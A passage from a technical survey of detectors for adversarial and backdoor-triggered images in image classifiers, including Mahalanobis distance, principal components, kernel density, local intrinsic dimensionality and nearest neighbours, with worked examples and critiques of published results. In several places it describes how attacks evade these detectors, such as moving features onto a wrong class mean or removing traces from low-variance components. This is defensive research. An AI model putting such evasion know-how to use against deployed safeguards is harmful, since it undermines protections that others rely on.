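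The first flagged image alone gives a poor estimate of the trigger's direction, because the difference between one image and the clean average includes everything particular to that image as well as the trigger. For a sticker-like trigger on CIFAR-10, FIRE's accuracy rose from 22.6% on the first flagged image to 86.2% by the tenth. Across all 21 networks, its accuracy at the tenth image ranged from 42% to 89% and was always higher than that of ZIP, which cleans the image with a generative model. FIRE took 11 to 27 milliseconds per image, compared with about 1.4 seconds for ZIP. In three of the traffic-sign networks, however, FIRE's accuracy was lower at the tenth image than at the first.

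The weak point is the assumption that flagged images contain the trigger. Ahlers and colleagues tested streams in which some of the flagged images were really clean. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the tenth image fell from 72.8% to 71.6% when 10% were clean, and to 68.5% when 20% were. In the previous section's base-rate example, a detector with 95% detection and 5% false alarms would produce a stream that is 98% clean, so the estimated direction would contain very little of the trigger. FIRE also looks for a depth at which the label changes, but a clean image usually starts with the right label.

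## How far from the clean classes do adversarial images lie?

The detectors in the previous section learn from examples of attacks and can lose much of their accuracy on attacks missing from their training data. A defender can instead describe only the clean images and flag any image that fits the description poorly. These detectors usually measure how far an image's features lie from those of clean images, so their accuracy depends heavily on the distance measure and on which directions in feature space it includes.

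### Distance to the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built the best-known detector of this kind. They take a trained classifier and average the feature vectors of the training images in each class $c$ to get a class mean $\mu_c$. They then subtract from each training image the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all the differences. A new image with feature vector $z$ gets the score

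$$d^2(z)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, and the detector flags images for which it is large.

The cat and dog pictures from the first section have class means (3,3) and (7,1) and the same covariance. All four clean cats have a squared distance of 2 from the cat mean. The two poisoned pictures, at (4,2) and (5,3), have squared distances of 8.5 and 8, so any threshold between 2 and 8 separates them from the clean cats. The defender needs no examples of attacked pictures but must know that the four cats are clean.

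Because the score uses only the nearest class, it can miss an adversarial image that lies close to the wrong one. If an attack moves a cat picture exactly onto the dog mean at (7,1), the picture scores zero, lower than any clean picture. A successful attack has to push the last layer's features towards the wrong class, so it could easily move them part of the way to that class's mean. Earlier layers may still reveal the attack. Lee and colleagues found that their score often worked better on early layers than on the last one for DeepFool, an attack that looks for the closest image on the other side of a decision boundary.

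### Why one covariance for every class?

Sharing the covariance makes the model a linear discriminant with many classes. If each class is Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$, covariance $\Sigma$ and frequency $\pi_c$, the term $-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ is the same for every class and cancels, as it did with two groups. The probability of class $c$ is then

$$P(c\mid z)\propto\exp\left(\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\pi_c\right)$$

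An ordinary network uses softmax, which computes $\exp(w_c^\top z+b_c)$ for each class and divides it by the sum over all classes. The two formulas agree if $w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and $b_c$ equals the remaining terms. The difference between the weights of classes $i$ and $j$ is then $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_i-\mu_j)$, which is Fisher's direction.

Lee and colleagues conclude from this that the features of a softmax classifier "might also follow" Gaussian distributions with a shared covariance. The hedge is necessary because, although Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, a softmax classifier can also work well on features with many other distributions. As experimental support, they assigned test images to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance, and this was as accurate as the network's own output. But detection depends mainly on how well the distances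 measure how unusual an image is, which this test doesn't show. When the distances to two classes are compared, $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ cancels again, so the classification could be perfect even if the distances were poor measures of unusualness.

Sharing one covariance across classes is also more practical. CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, has 500 training images per class. Lee and colleagues' ResNet has 512 features in its last layer before the output, so a covariance estimated from one class would have no inverse. Pooling all 50,000 images avoids this problem.

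### Nudging the image and combining the layers

The detector has two further steps. Before computing the final score, it changes every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class:

$$\hat x=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x d^2(x)\bigr)$$

This nudge has the same form as the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, but it is meant to make the image look more typical. Lee and colleagues tested it on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using house-number photographs from SVHN. These are out-of-distribution images, ordinary pictures of a kind the network was not trained on. The nudge raised the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.983.

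Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that a very small nudge moved the house numbers closer to their class by more than it moved the clean images. This is the opposite of what one might expect, and it should make the house numbers harder to detect. With a larger nudge, the house numbers overshot and ended up farther away than they started, while the clean images were still closer than before. Nudging also did not help for every network and data set, so $\varepsilon$ has to be chosen carefully.

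The other step combines several layers. For each layer, the detector averages each feature over the positions in the image, then computes class means, a covariance and a distance $d_\ell^2$. The final score is $\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell d_\ell^2$, where logistic regression sets the weights $\alpha_\ell$. This regression needs both normal and attacked images, so the complete detector is not fitted to clean data alone. Lee and colleagues used a tenth of the test images for it, together with attacked copies and copies with random noise. They labelled the noisy copies as normal so that the detector would not simply learn to flag noise.

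This method depends much less on attack examples than those in the previous section, because it has only a few weights to fit. To test this, Lee and colleagues fitted the weights on the one-step attack alone. On CIFAR-10 with DenseNet, another common type of network, the AUROC for DeepFool was 0.834 whether the weights were fitted on DeepFool or on the one-step attack. On SVHN with ResNet, it fell from 0.957 with the DeepFool weights to 0.722 with the one-step weights. A defender without attack examples can weight every layer equally, as *TrustMix* (2026) does when it uses these distances to measure how far new data have drifted from the training data, but a layer that carries no signal then adds noise to the score.

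### Large changes are easy to detect

Lee and colleagues' 2018 results vary widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10 with DenseNet, the AUROC was 0.999 for the one-step attack and 0.998 for a version that repeats small steps, but 0.834 for DeepFool and 0.873 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Kamoi and Kobayashi later repeated the experiment and got 0.849 for Carlini–Wagner and almost the same values for the others. If the scores of clean and attacked images were Gaussian with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch only about 43% of attacked images at a false positive rate of 5%.

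The size of the change explains part of the difference. The largest change to any pixel averaged 0.21 for the one-step attack, 0.05 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.30 for DeepFool. Yet DeepFool was the hardest to detect, so the largest change doesn't explain the difference by itself. The one-step attack changes nearly every pixel by the full amount, whereas DeepFool can change a few pixels a lot and most of them very little.

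The one-step attack was also the least effective. DenseNet still classified 20% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 0.1% for Carlini–Wagner and 0.2% for DeepFool. A near-perfect AUROC on the one-step attack is therefore weak evidence that the detector would stop an attacker who could choose the method.

ResNet gave better results on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 0.916 for DeepFool and 0.958 for Carlini–Wagner. The paper's introduction gives 95.8% as the share of Carlini–Wagner images detected when 5% of clean images are flagged, but in the results table it is the AUROC, a weaker claim. The best earlier detector in the comparison, which uses distances to an image's nearest neighbours, had an AUROC of 0.822 on the same network and attack.

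### Looking where clean images hardly vary

Detectors based on principal components had already suggested where a signal might come from. The principal components of a data set are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them. They are the eigenvectors $u_i$ of the covariance matrix, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a mean $\mu$ is a sum over these directions:

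$$d^2(z)=\sum_i\frac{\bigl(u_i^\top(z-\mu)\bigr)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Each term is divided by the variance, so a small shift in a direction where clean images hardly vary can count for more than a large shift in a direction where they vary a lot.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, applied this idea to pixels instead of network features. They computed the principal components of the clean training images, expressed each new image in those components, and divided each coefficient by its standard deviation. The score is the variance among the last coefficients. For CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 pixel values, these could be, for example, the coefficients from the 2,500th onward. This variance is nearly the same as the average of the last terms in the sum above.

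A rough calculation shows why these coefficients respond to an attack. The one-step attack on CIFAR-10 moved each pixel value by up to 10/255, or about 0.04. Rotating this change into the principal components preserves its total length, so the root-mean-square shift per component is still about 0.04. Suppose clean images have a standard deviation of 10 along the first component and 0.01 along the last. A shift of 0.04 is then 0.004 standard deviations along the first and 4 along the last. Photographs vary mostly in broad areas of light and colour and much less in fine pixel-to-pixel noise, and an attack that changes every pixel adds a lot of that noise.

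Hendrycks and Gimpel detected the one-step attack with an AUROC of 1.00 on all three of their data sets. For a repeated attack with steps a tenth as large, the AUROC was 0.92 on small ImageNet pictures, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The MNIST result is less impressive than it looks because, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) points out, the last components for MNIST consist almost entirely of border pixels that are blank in nearly every clean digit.

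Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, looked for the same pattern inside a network. They computed principal components from the features of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using a 4,096-feature layer near the end of the VGG-16 network, and compared the photographs with 4,000 adversarial images. On the first two components, the adversarial images looked normal and lay mostly near the centre. On much later components, such as the 3,547th and the 3,844th, some were 5 or 10 standard deviations from the mean. Clean images looked close to Gaussian there, so a deviation that large should almost never happen by chance. Li and Li attribute the Gaussian shape to the fact that each coefficient adds up many nearly independent features, since such sums tend to be Gaussian.

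Along the first 500 to 700 components, the adversarial images varied less than the clean ones. The network's scores before softmax fit this pattern. A clean image had on average one class with a score above 20, but only about one adversarial image in a hundred had such a class. The adversarial images still got probabilities above 90% because their scores for all the other classes had fallen even further. A detector that uses ordinary distance gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance, so it could rate these adversarial images as more typical than clean ones.

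A classifier that Li and Li built on the last components was more than 99% accurate. They abandoned it because those components hardly affect the network's output, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the traces from them and still fool the network.

Their published detector uses earlier layers and treats each image as a sample of many points, one for each position in the layer's output. It records the minimum, maximum and quartiles of each feature over those positions, and the average size of the coefficient for each principal component. A chain of linear support vector machines then checks one layer after another and accepts an image as soon as it looks clearly clean. Like the detectors in the previous section, this one is trained on labelled attacks, in this case 2,000 adversarial images. It was 90.7% accurate on VGG-16, with an AUROC of 0.935 according to the slides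 of a talk on the same work (Li and Li, *Characterizing adversarial examples in deep networks with convolutional filter statistics*). On AlexNet, an older network, it was 83.4% accurate. The AlexNet detector was also 97.3% accurate on images from an evolutionary algorithm that it had never seen in training, but this is a fairly easy test because those images look like abstract patterns and have very unnatural statistics.

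### How much do the classes matter?

Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted that the Mahalanobis detector works for the reason Lee and colleagues gave. In a network with only two features in its last layer, the classes form long clouds that point outward from the origin in different directions, so no single covariance fits them all. The detector still performs well in practice, and they suspected that it relies on directions that have little to do with telling classes apart.

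To test this, they computed the principal components of ResNet's last-layer features on CIFAR-10. The first nine explained about 70% of the variance. A logistic regression on those nine classified 94.1% of the images correctly, the same as one on all 512. One on the other 503 classified only 20.5% correctly, where guessing would give 10%. They then used the Mahalanobis distance, and parts of it, to detect images of house numbers from SVHN. The 503 low-variance components alone detected them about as well as the full distance did (AUROC 0.941 and 0.939), and better than the nine high-variance components (0.881).

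They also removed the classes from the model. This version uses one overall mean and covariance, and measures every image's distance from that mean. On house numbers its AUROC was again 0.939. The following table shows its results on adversarial images. All versions in the table use nudging and several layers, and the one in the last column also leaves out the first nine components.

| Network and data | Attack | Original score | No classes | No classes, first nine components removed |
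|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | One-step | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 0.834 | 0.811 | 0.820 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.849 | 0.823 | 0.839 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | DeepFool | 0.853 | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.902 |

On CIFAR-10 with DenseNet, ignoring the classes lowers detection performance by at most 0.03. Geometry may explain why the loss is so small. Ten class means lie in a space of at most nine dimensions, just as three points lie in a plane. In every direction perpendicular to that space, the class means all coincide with the overall mean, so it doesn't matter which one the detector subtracts. With 512 features, there are at least 503 such directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi call their choice of nine components arbitrary, but nine is also the maximum dimension of the space containing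 the class means.

A hundred class means can take up 99 dimensions, so classes should matter more on CIFAR-100. The drop of 0.12 for DeepFool on ResNet fits that expectation better than the drop of less than 0.02 for Carlini–Wagner on the same network. The claim that the classes are unnecessary is therefore a good approximation for only some attacks and networks.

Another experiment suggests that the distance and the network's confidence carry different information. Kamoi and Kobayashi combined their class-free distance with ODIN, a detector based on the network's confidence. On CIFAR-100 with DenseNet, they fitted the combination on the one-step attack and tested it on the repeated-step version. The distance alone had an AUROC of 0.981, but the combination had 0.090, so it nearly always ranked clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. A single step probably leaves the network unsure,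 while repeated steps make it confident in the wrong answer, so a rule that treats low confidence as a sign of attack mistakes the repeated-step images for clean ones. The same combination worked well on out-of-distribution images, where nobody is manipulating the confidence.

The signal in the low-variance directions also depends on how the network was trained. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested networks that have no softmax layer and are trained to place images of the same class close together. The task was to distinguish one collection of handwritten characters from another. On one such network, ordinary distance had an AUROC of 0.847 and Mahalanobis distance 0.803. On an ordinary classifier with the same architecture, the AUROCs were 0.475 and 0.807. These tests used out-of-distribution images, so it is less certain that the result applies to attacks.

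### The cost of not knowing the direction

A distance score adds up deviations in all directions, including the many that the attack did not change. For example, if clean images have 512 whitened Gaussian features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared distance of a clean image from the mean is a sum of 512 squares. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean 512 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2\times512}=32$.

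Suppose an attack shifts every image by 5 standard deviations along one axis. The average squared distance rises by $5^2=25$, from 512 to 537. This increase is less than one standard deviation of the clean scores. A defender who knew the axis could look only at the position along it, where clean images have a standard deviation of 1 and attacked images are shifted by 5.

| What the defender measures | Average shift, in clean standard deviations | AUROC | Detected at 5% false positives |
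|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance in all 512 dimensions | 0.8 | 0.70 | about 20% |
| Squared distance in the right 50 dimensions | 2.5 | about 0.92 | about 69% |
| Position along the right axis | 5 | 0.9998 | over 99.9% |

Catching 95% of the attacked images at a 5% false positive rate requires a shift of about 3.3 standard deviations if the detector measures position along the axis, and about 10.8 if it measures distance in 512 dimensions. The gap widens slowly as dimensions are added, because the noise in the squared distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions and the signal grows with the square of the shift. With sixteen times as many dimensions, the shift required for distance would roughly double.

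The middle row of the table shows the case Hendrycks and Gimpel hoped for. They did not know the exact direction of an attack, but they guessed that it would show up in the last components, and ignoring the rest removes most of the noise. Removing only nine of 512 components, as Kamoi and Kobayashi did, reduces the standard deviation of the clean scores from 32 to 31.7, so their result shows where the signal is but barely improves detection.

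The comparison favours the known axis because the attack in this example always shifts images in the same direction. If each image moved 5 standard deviations in its own random direction, a test along any single axis would miss nearly all of them, but the distance score would work exactly as well as before. A linear discriminant trained on one attack can perform almost as well as the known axis on that attack and still be useless on the next. Because the distance score covers all directions, it is much less sensitive to small shifts, which may partly explain why it detects Carlini–Wagner images poorly.

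### Comparisons from 2026

Researchers still use the 2018 detector as a baseline, and recent results are mostly worse than the original ones. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, ran it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a smaller network than the 34-layer one in the original experiments. They report accuracy at telling clean images from attacked ones:

| Attack | Accuracy of the Mahalanobis detector |
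|---|---|
| PGD (repeated gradient steps) | 91.3% |
| Square (random search, no gradients) | 89.2% |
| Visible patch | 86.4% |
| One-step | 73.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 73.6% |
| AutoAttack (several strong attacks combined) | 68.9% |
| Rotation of colours or content | 50.3% |
| Changes to image frequencies | 49.9% |
| Blur | 49.8% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50% if half the images were attacked. The figure for the one-step attack is hard to reconcile with the 2018 AUROC of 0.999, which would allow an accuracy close to 99% with a well-placed threshold. A smaller step size, different layers or a badly placed threshold could each explain the gap. Kaul and colleagues were also testing their own rival detector, which scored above 95% on all of these attacks except blur, and researchers seldom tune a baseline as carefully as their own method.

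They also tested a vision transformer (ViT), which divides a picture into patches and processes them together. Here they report the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate. The Mahalanobis detector scored between 0.65 and 0.67 on all six attacks. If half the test images are attacked, flagging every image gives a precision of 50%, a true positive rate of 100% and an F1 score of 0.67. The detector may therefore have learned very little about this network, even on PGD, where its F1 score was 0.91 with ResNet-18.

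The Mahalanobis detector did better in medical imaging. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested it on networks that classify radiological images as healthy or diseased, and it detected typical attacks well when the attacker had full access to the classifier. For the vision transformer, the detector could use only one layer because using more required too much computation. The paper's own method needs no means or covariances, since it adds random noise to an image and checks whether the prediction changes.

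*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) also uses the detector as a baseline, and claims to match or beat the older methods on the one-step attack and its repeated version on CIFAR-10. The 2018 scores on those attacks were already close to 1, which leaves little room for improvement. Even a perfect score can be misleading if the clean reference images are too narrow a sample. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026), a Mahalanobis detector that combined several layers had an AUROC of 1.000 in a pilot but then caught none of the attacked images in the full test set.

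## What if clean features are not Gaussian?

The detectors in the previous section summarize each class by a mean and a covariance, which describe the class completely only if its features are Gaussian. When they are not, a detector can fail on everyday photographs and on standard attacks that were not designed to evade it.

### Equal means, unequal spread

A feature might have mean 0 for both clean and attacked images, but variance 1 for clean images and 9 for attacked ones. Its Fisher ratio is zero because the means are equal, and its AUROC is 0.5. But attacked images have extreme values much more often, in both directions. Flagging absolute values above 1.57 catches 60% of attacked images at a 12% false positive rate, and the absolute value has an AUROC of 0.80.

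The threshold comes from comparing two Gaussian densities, as in Fisher's case, but with a separate covariance for each group:

$$\log\frac{p_1(z)}{p_0(z)}=\tfrac12(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)-\tfrac12(z-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma_1^{-1}(z-\mu_1)+\tfrac12\log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma_1|}$$

Statisticians call this the quadratic discriminant. In the example it equals $\tfrac49z^2-\log3$, which is positive when $|z|$ exceeds 1.57. Differences in spread add up over features, so with ten independent features like this one, flagging images whose squared values sum to more than 24.7 catches 98.7% of attacked images and wrongly flags 0.6% of clean ones.

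The full rule requires the covariance of the attacked images. For 512 features, this covariance has 131,328 separate entries, so the defender would need many examples of the attack to estimate it. The Mahalanobis score keeps only the first term, which depends on clean images alone. It works here because the attacked images are more spread out. If the variances were swapped, attacked images would lie closer to the mean than clean ones, and the distance would have an AUROC of 0.20. Li and Li found both patterns in one network, on different principal components.

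Clean classes can also differ from one another in spread. Kamoi and Kobayashi attribute the elongated class clusters they observed to the softmax classifier. It compares inner products, so a feature vector's direction largely decides its class, while its length can vary. Suppose one class has variance 1, another has variance 9, and the detector uses the pooled variance of 5. A threshold set for a 5% false positive rate then flags images more than 4.4 from their class mean, which includes 14% of the clean images in the wide class and almost none in the narrow one. If an attack moved every image in the narrow class by four of that class's standard deviations, the detector would miss about two thirds of them.

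### A class mean in empty space

Suppose the class "dog" contains three indoor pictures, at −5, −4 and −3 on some feature, and three outdoor pictures, at 3, 4 and 5. The class mean is 0 and the variance is 16.7, so the six pictures have squared Mahalanobis distances between 0.5 and 1.5. An attacked picture at 0 has distance 0, so the detector ranks it as more typical than every real dog picture, even though the nearest of them is three units away.

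Giving each group its own mean solves the problem. The variance within each group is 0.67, so the attacked picture has a squared distance of 24 from the nearer mean, while no clean dog has more than 1.5. But the defender has to know how many groups there are, and that is much harder to see with hundreds of features. The collapse that Papyan and colleagues observed would merge such groups in the last layer, at least for training images. The groups are less likely to have merged in the early layers, which many detectors also use.

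### Compressed photographs

A description of clean images can also go out of date. For example, saving a photograph as a JPEG discards some of its fine detail, so its features may be unlike anything in the reference set even though the picture is still clean.

*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* tested this on two networks that classify face images as real or fake. The team fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class and scored every image by its distance from the nearer class mean. They compared 1,002 adversarial images with compressed clean video frames. At JPEG quality 80, the AUROC was 0.182 on one network and 0.072 on the other. At a lower quality, it was 0.022 and 0.010, so compressed clean frames almost always scored as more suspicious than adversarial images. Compression probably disturbs the same low-variance directions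 that make this distance sensitive to attacks.

Reversing the score would not have helped, because the AUROCs for attacked pictures against all the others together were 0.515 and 0.427. However, the attack was gentle, changing each pixel value by at most 2/255, and the team had designed it to survive compression. A stronger attack might have moved the pictures farther out than compression did.

In the pilot, the multi-layer version separated attacked pictures from JPEG-compressed ones perfectly, although two of its five layers had AUROCs of only 0.463 and 0.193 on that task. In the full test, it caught no attacks. The average distance had risen from 224 to 1,514, so the boundary from the pilot no longer worked. The distance may have risen because the pilot had only 100 pictures per category, and shrinkage affects a covariance estimate more strongly when the sample is small. This seems more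 likely than the team's explanation that the larger data set had a broader covariance, which should make Mahalanobis distances shorter.

The same team's detector without Gaussians also failed on JPEG-compressed pictures. It cropped each picture in three ways, measured how much each crop changed the outputs of eight networks, and gave the resulting 24 numbers to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Its AUROC was 0.981 in the pilot, but in the full test set it wrongly flagged 6.7% of clean pictures with an estimated JPEG quality of at least 90 and 87.2% of those below 50. So a detector can depend on how people saved their pictures even if it assumes nothing about the shape of the clean data.

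### Training the features to fit the model

One reply to non-Gaussian features is to train the network so that its features fit the model better. Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, fix the class means before training begins. They model each class as a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction and place the means as far apart as possible for a given length. For $L$ classes and squared length $C$, the means satisfy

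$$\mu_i^\top\mu_j=\begin{cases}C & i=j\\ -C/(L-1) & i\neq j\end{cases}$$

The class means form an equilateral triangle when there are three classes and a regular tetrahedron when there are four. With ten classes and $C=100$, the values used on CIFAR-10, any two means are 14.9 apart, so an image at its class mean has to move about 7.5 standard deviations to reach the nearest boundary.

The network learns to send images to the right class under this model, where

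$$P(k\mid z)\propto\exp\left(-\tfrac12\|z-\mu_k\|^2\right)$$

This does less to make the features Gaussian than it appears to. The term $\|z\|^2$ cancels, as in Lee and colleagues' model, and so does the length of the means, which leaves $\exp(\mu_k^\top z)$. The training loss therefore keeps falling as a feature vector moves past its class mean in the same direction, and it doesn't require the features to form a round cloud around that mean. The trained features do look more orderly in a plot than those from an ordinary network.

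Pang and colleagues measured how well their network classifies attacked images, and did not build a detector. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1, accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 20.0% for an ordinary network to 91.3% for theirs, and accuracy under the repeated-step attack rose from 5.5% to 91.2%. The error on clean images rose from 7.1% to 8.0%.

The Carlini–Wagner attack still fooled the new network nearly every time, though it needed an average change of 2.80 on the 0–255 pixel scale (0.011 on a 0–1 scale), compared with 0.67 before. Yet accuracy was still 89.7% under the repeated-step attack, which was allowed changes of up to 0.20 on the 0–1 scale. That attack likely missed misclassified images well within its limit, so the accuracy figures probably overstate how robust the network is.

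### Kernel density

Other detectors leave the features as they are and compare a new image with individual clean ones. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, estimate how densely clean images surround it. Each training image $z_i$ of the class that the network predicts contributes an amount that falls with its distance from the new image $z$:

$$\mathrm{KD}(z)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{\|z-z_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

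The detector flags images with low density. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how far away a training image can be and still count.

With $\sigma=1$, the density in the dog example is 0.37 at the outdoor picture at 4 and 0.004 at the attacked picture at 0, so this score works even with two groups. With $\sigma=10$, the densities are 0.86 and 0.92, and the attacked picture looks more typical again, because every dog counts almost equally and the density is highest near the middle.

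The method therefore assumes, instead of Gaussian features, that ordinary distance between feature vectors is meaningful and that one bandwidth suits all the clean data. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives a reason to measure the distances late in the network, where the class regions are flatter and more nearly linear than in pixel space. The bandwidth is harder to justify. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) tuned it for three data sets in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* and arrived at 3.79 for MNIST, 1.0 for SVHN and 0.26 for CIFAR-10. They used labelled attacks for the tuning, which a defender facing an unknown attack does not have.

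Feinman and colleagues combined density with uncertainty, which they measured by how much the network's output varied over repeated runs with some of its features randomly switched off. The combination reached an AUROC of 0.90 or more in some cases. Density works best when an attack moves the image far from the clean data. In the tests by Ma and colleagues on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.987 for an attack that always takes 50 gradient steps, but 0.684 for a version that stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, and 0.649 for the one-step attack.

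### How distances to neighbours grow

Ma and colleagues construct an example in which density cannot separate a clean point from an adversarial one. Each point has 50 neighbours nearby, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density. But the clean point's neighbours lie roughly along a curve, while the adversarial point's neighbours surround it.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures this difference. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them takes in twice as many neighbours. On a plane it takes in four times as many, and in $m$ dimensions $2^m$ times as many. The growth rate therefore gives an estimate of the dimension. With $r_1\le\dots\le r_k$ for the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours, the estimate is

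$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Suppose the four nearest neighbours of one image are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The logarithms of 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 1 average −0.59, so the estimate is 1.7. Another image with neighbours at 2.2, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 has the same average distance, 2.5, but its estimate is 12.5. The estimate is high when the neighbours are all about equally far away.

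The detector is based on the idea that clean images lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the feature space. An attack can change every pixel, so it usually moves the image slightly off that surface, and its neighbours then come from several parts of the clean data. At each layer of the network, Ma and colleagues estimate an image's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from a random batch of 100 clean images, then combine the estimates with a logistic regression. They train the regression on clean images, attacked images, and clean images with added random noise, labelling the noisy ones as normal.

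The score probably does not measure a local dimension. On CIFAR-10 it uses an image's 20 nearest neighbours in a batch of 100, which contains about ten images of each class. Even if the closest neighbours are all of the image's own class, about ten of the 20 must come from other classes. A clean image therefore has some close neighbours and some distant ones, which gives a low estimate. An image between classes is about equally far from all its neighbours, which gives a high one. The same effect appears in the dog example, which has only one feature. With four neighbours, the attacked picture at 0 has an estimate of 7.0, while the clean dogs have estimates between 0.9 and 1.2.

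The score detects attacks better than kernel density does. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.989 against 0.914 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, and 0.824 against 0.649 for the one-step attack. The method requires a reference batch of clean images and a feature space where ratios of distances are meaningful. The estimate depends on how the features are scaled relative to each other, so multiplying just one by ten could change it greatly, while multiplying them all by ten would have no effect.

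### The labels of the neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel's *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) uses the neighbours' classes instead of their distances. The method finds the training images nearest to a new image at each layer and counts how many, across all layers, have a different label from the one being considered. It compares this count, called nonconformity, with the counts for clean images that the network did not train on. For example, an image that the network classifies as a fish might have 20 neighbours, five at each of four layers, of which 12 are not fish. If only 1% of the held-out clean images have a nonconformity of 12 or more, the prediction has little support.

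This comparison controls the false positive rate however the features are distributed, as long as new clean images come from the same source as the held-out ones. Compressed photographs would break that condition. The method also needs correct training labels and distances that tend to place images of the same class together, which is a demanding requirement for early layers. Papernot and McDaniel report that the resulting confidence accurately identifies inputs outside what the model has learned. Users can also inspect the neighbours, which are themselves pictures.

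### Comparing class means in random subspaces

In *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina describe a detector that needs only the class means. It multiplies the feature vector and all the class means by a random matrix that reduces 512 features to 16, then finds the nearest mean. It does this with eight different matrices and flags the image if the share of matrices that agree on the most common class is below a threshold.

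Their explanation is that an attack manipulates fragile features, which have more influence in some subspaces than in others, so the nearest class changes between subspaces. Clean images should stay nearest to the same mean in every subspace. They justify this with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which states that a random projection of $n$ points into $m$ dimensions can preserve all squared distances to within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$ if $m\ge8\log n/\varepsilon^2$. But for ten class means and one image, $m=16$ gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.1, an error of more than 100%, so the lemma guarantees nothing here. If the projections did preserve distances almost exactly, the nearest class would stay the same for attacked images too, and the method could not detect them.

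A simpler explanation is that the detector measures how clearly an image belongs to one class. Projecting to 16 dimensions changes each squared distance at random by about 35%. An image twice as far from the second-nearest class mean as from the nearest usually keeps the same nearest class. The nearest class often changes for an image almost halfway between two means, which is about where attacks that stop just past a decision boundary leave their images.

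Drenkow and colleagues set up the detector with 400 clean images and no attacked ones. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, across three networks and six attacks, its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98. The detector worked much better with more matrices. For the one-step attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the AUROC was 0.768 with two matrices, 0.955 with eight and 0.974 with 32. With two, the only possible results are agreement and disagreement. Keeping more dimensions made the detector worse, as the simpler explanation would predict. On SVHN with the same network, the AUROC for PGD fell from 0.957 with 16 dimensions to 0.779 with 128.

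Results were weaker on mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, where the AUROC was 0.74 to 0.79 for the five attacks other than random noise. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker aimed for a particular wrong class, the AUROC was 0.86 to 0.89 for three of the attacks and about 0.52 for the one-step attack. Such targeted attacks may push images deeper into the wrong class, where the matrices agree again.

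### Predicting late features from early ones

An attack that changes an image very little should change the outputs of the early layers only slightly and those of the last layers a lot. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, train a small neural network on clean images to predict the features in the last layer before the output from parts of the outputs of a few earlier layers. For an attacked image, the prediction stays close to the original image's features, but the actual features have changed, so the prediction error is large. The detector flags an image if its error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on clean training images.

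Mumcu and Yilmaz offer a theorem that an attack always changes the last layer's output more than the first layer's. The theorem cannot hold for every network. Multiplying the first layer's output by 100 and dividing the next layer's weights by 100 leaves the classifications unchanged, but makes the change in the first layer 100 times larger. The last layer's output consists of probabilities, which cannot change by more than 1. The claim is more plausible if changes are measured relative to the size of each layer's values. By that measure, they found the expected pattern in ResNet-50 under PGD.

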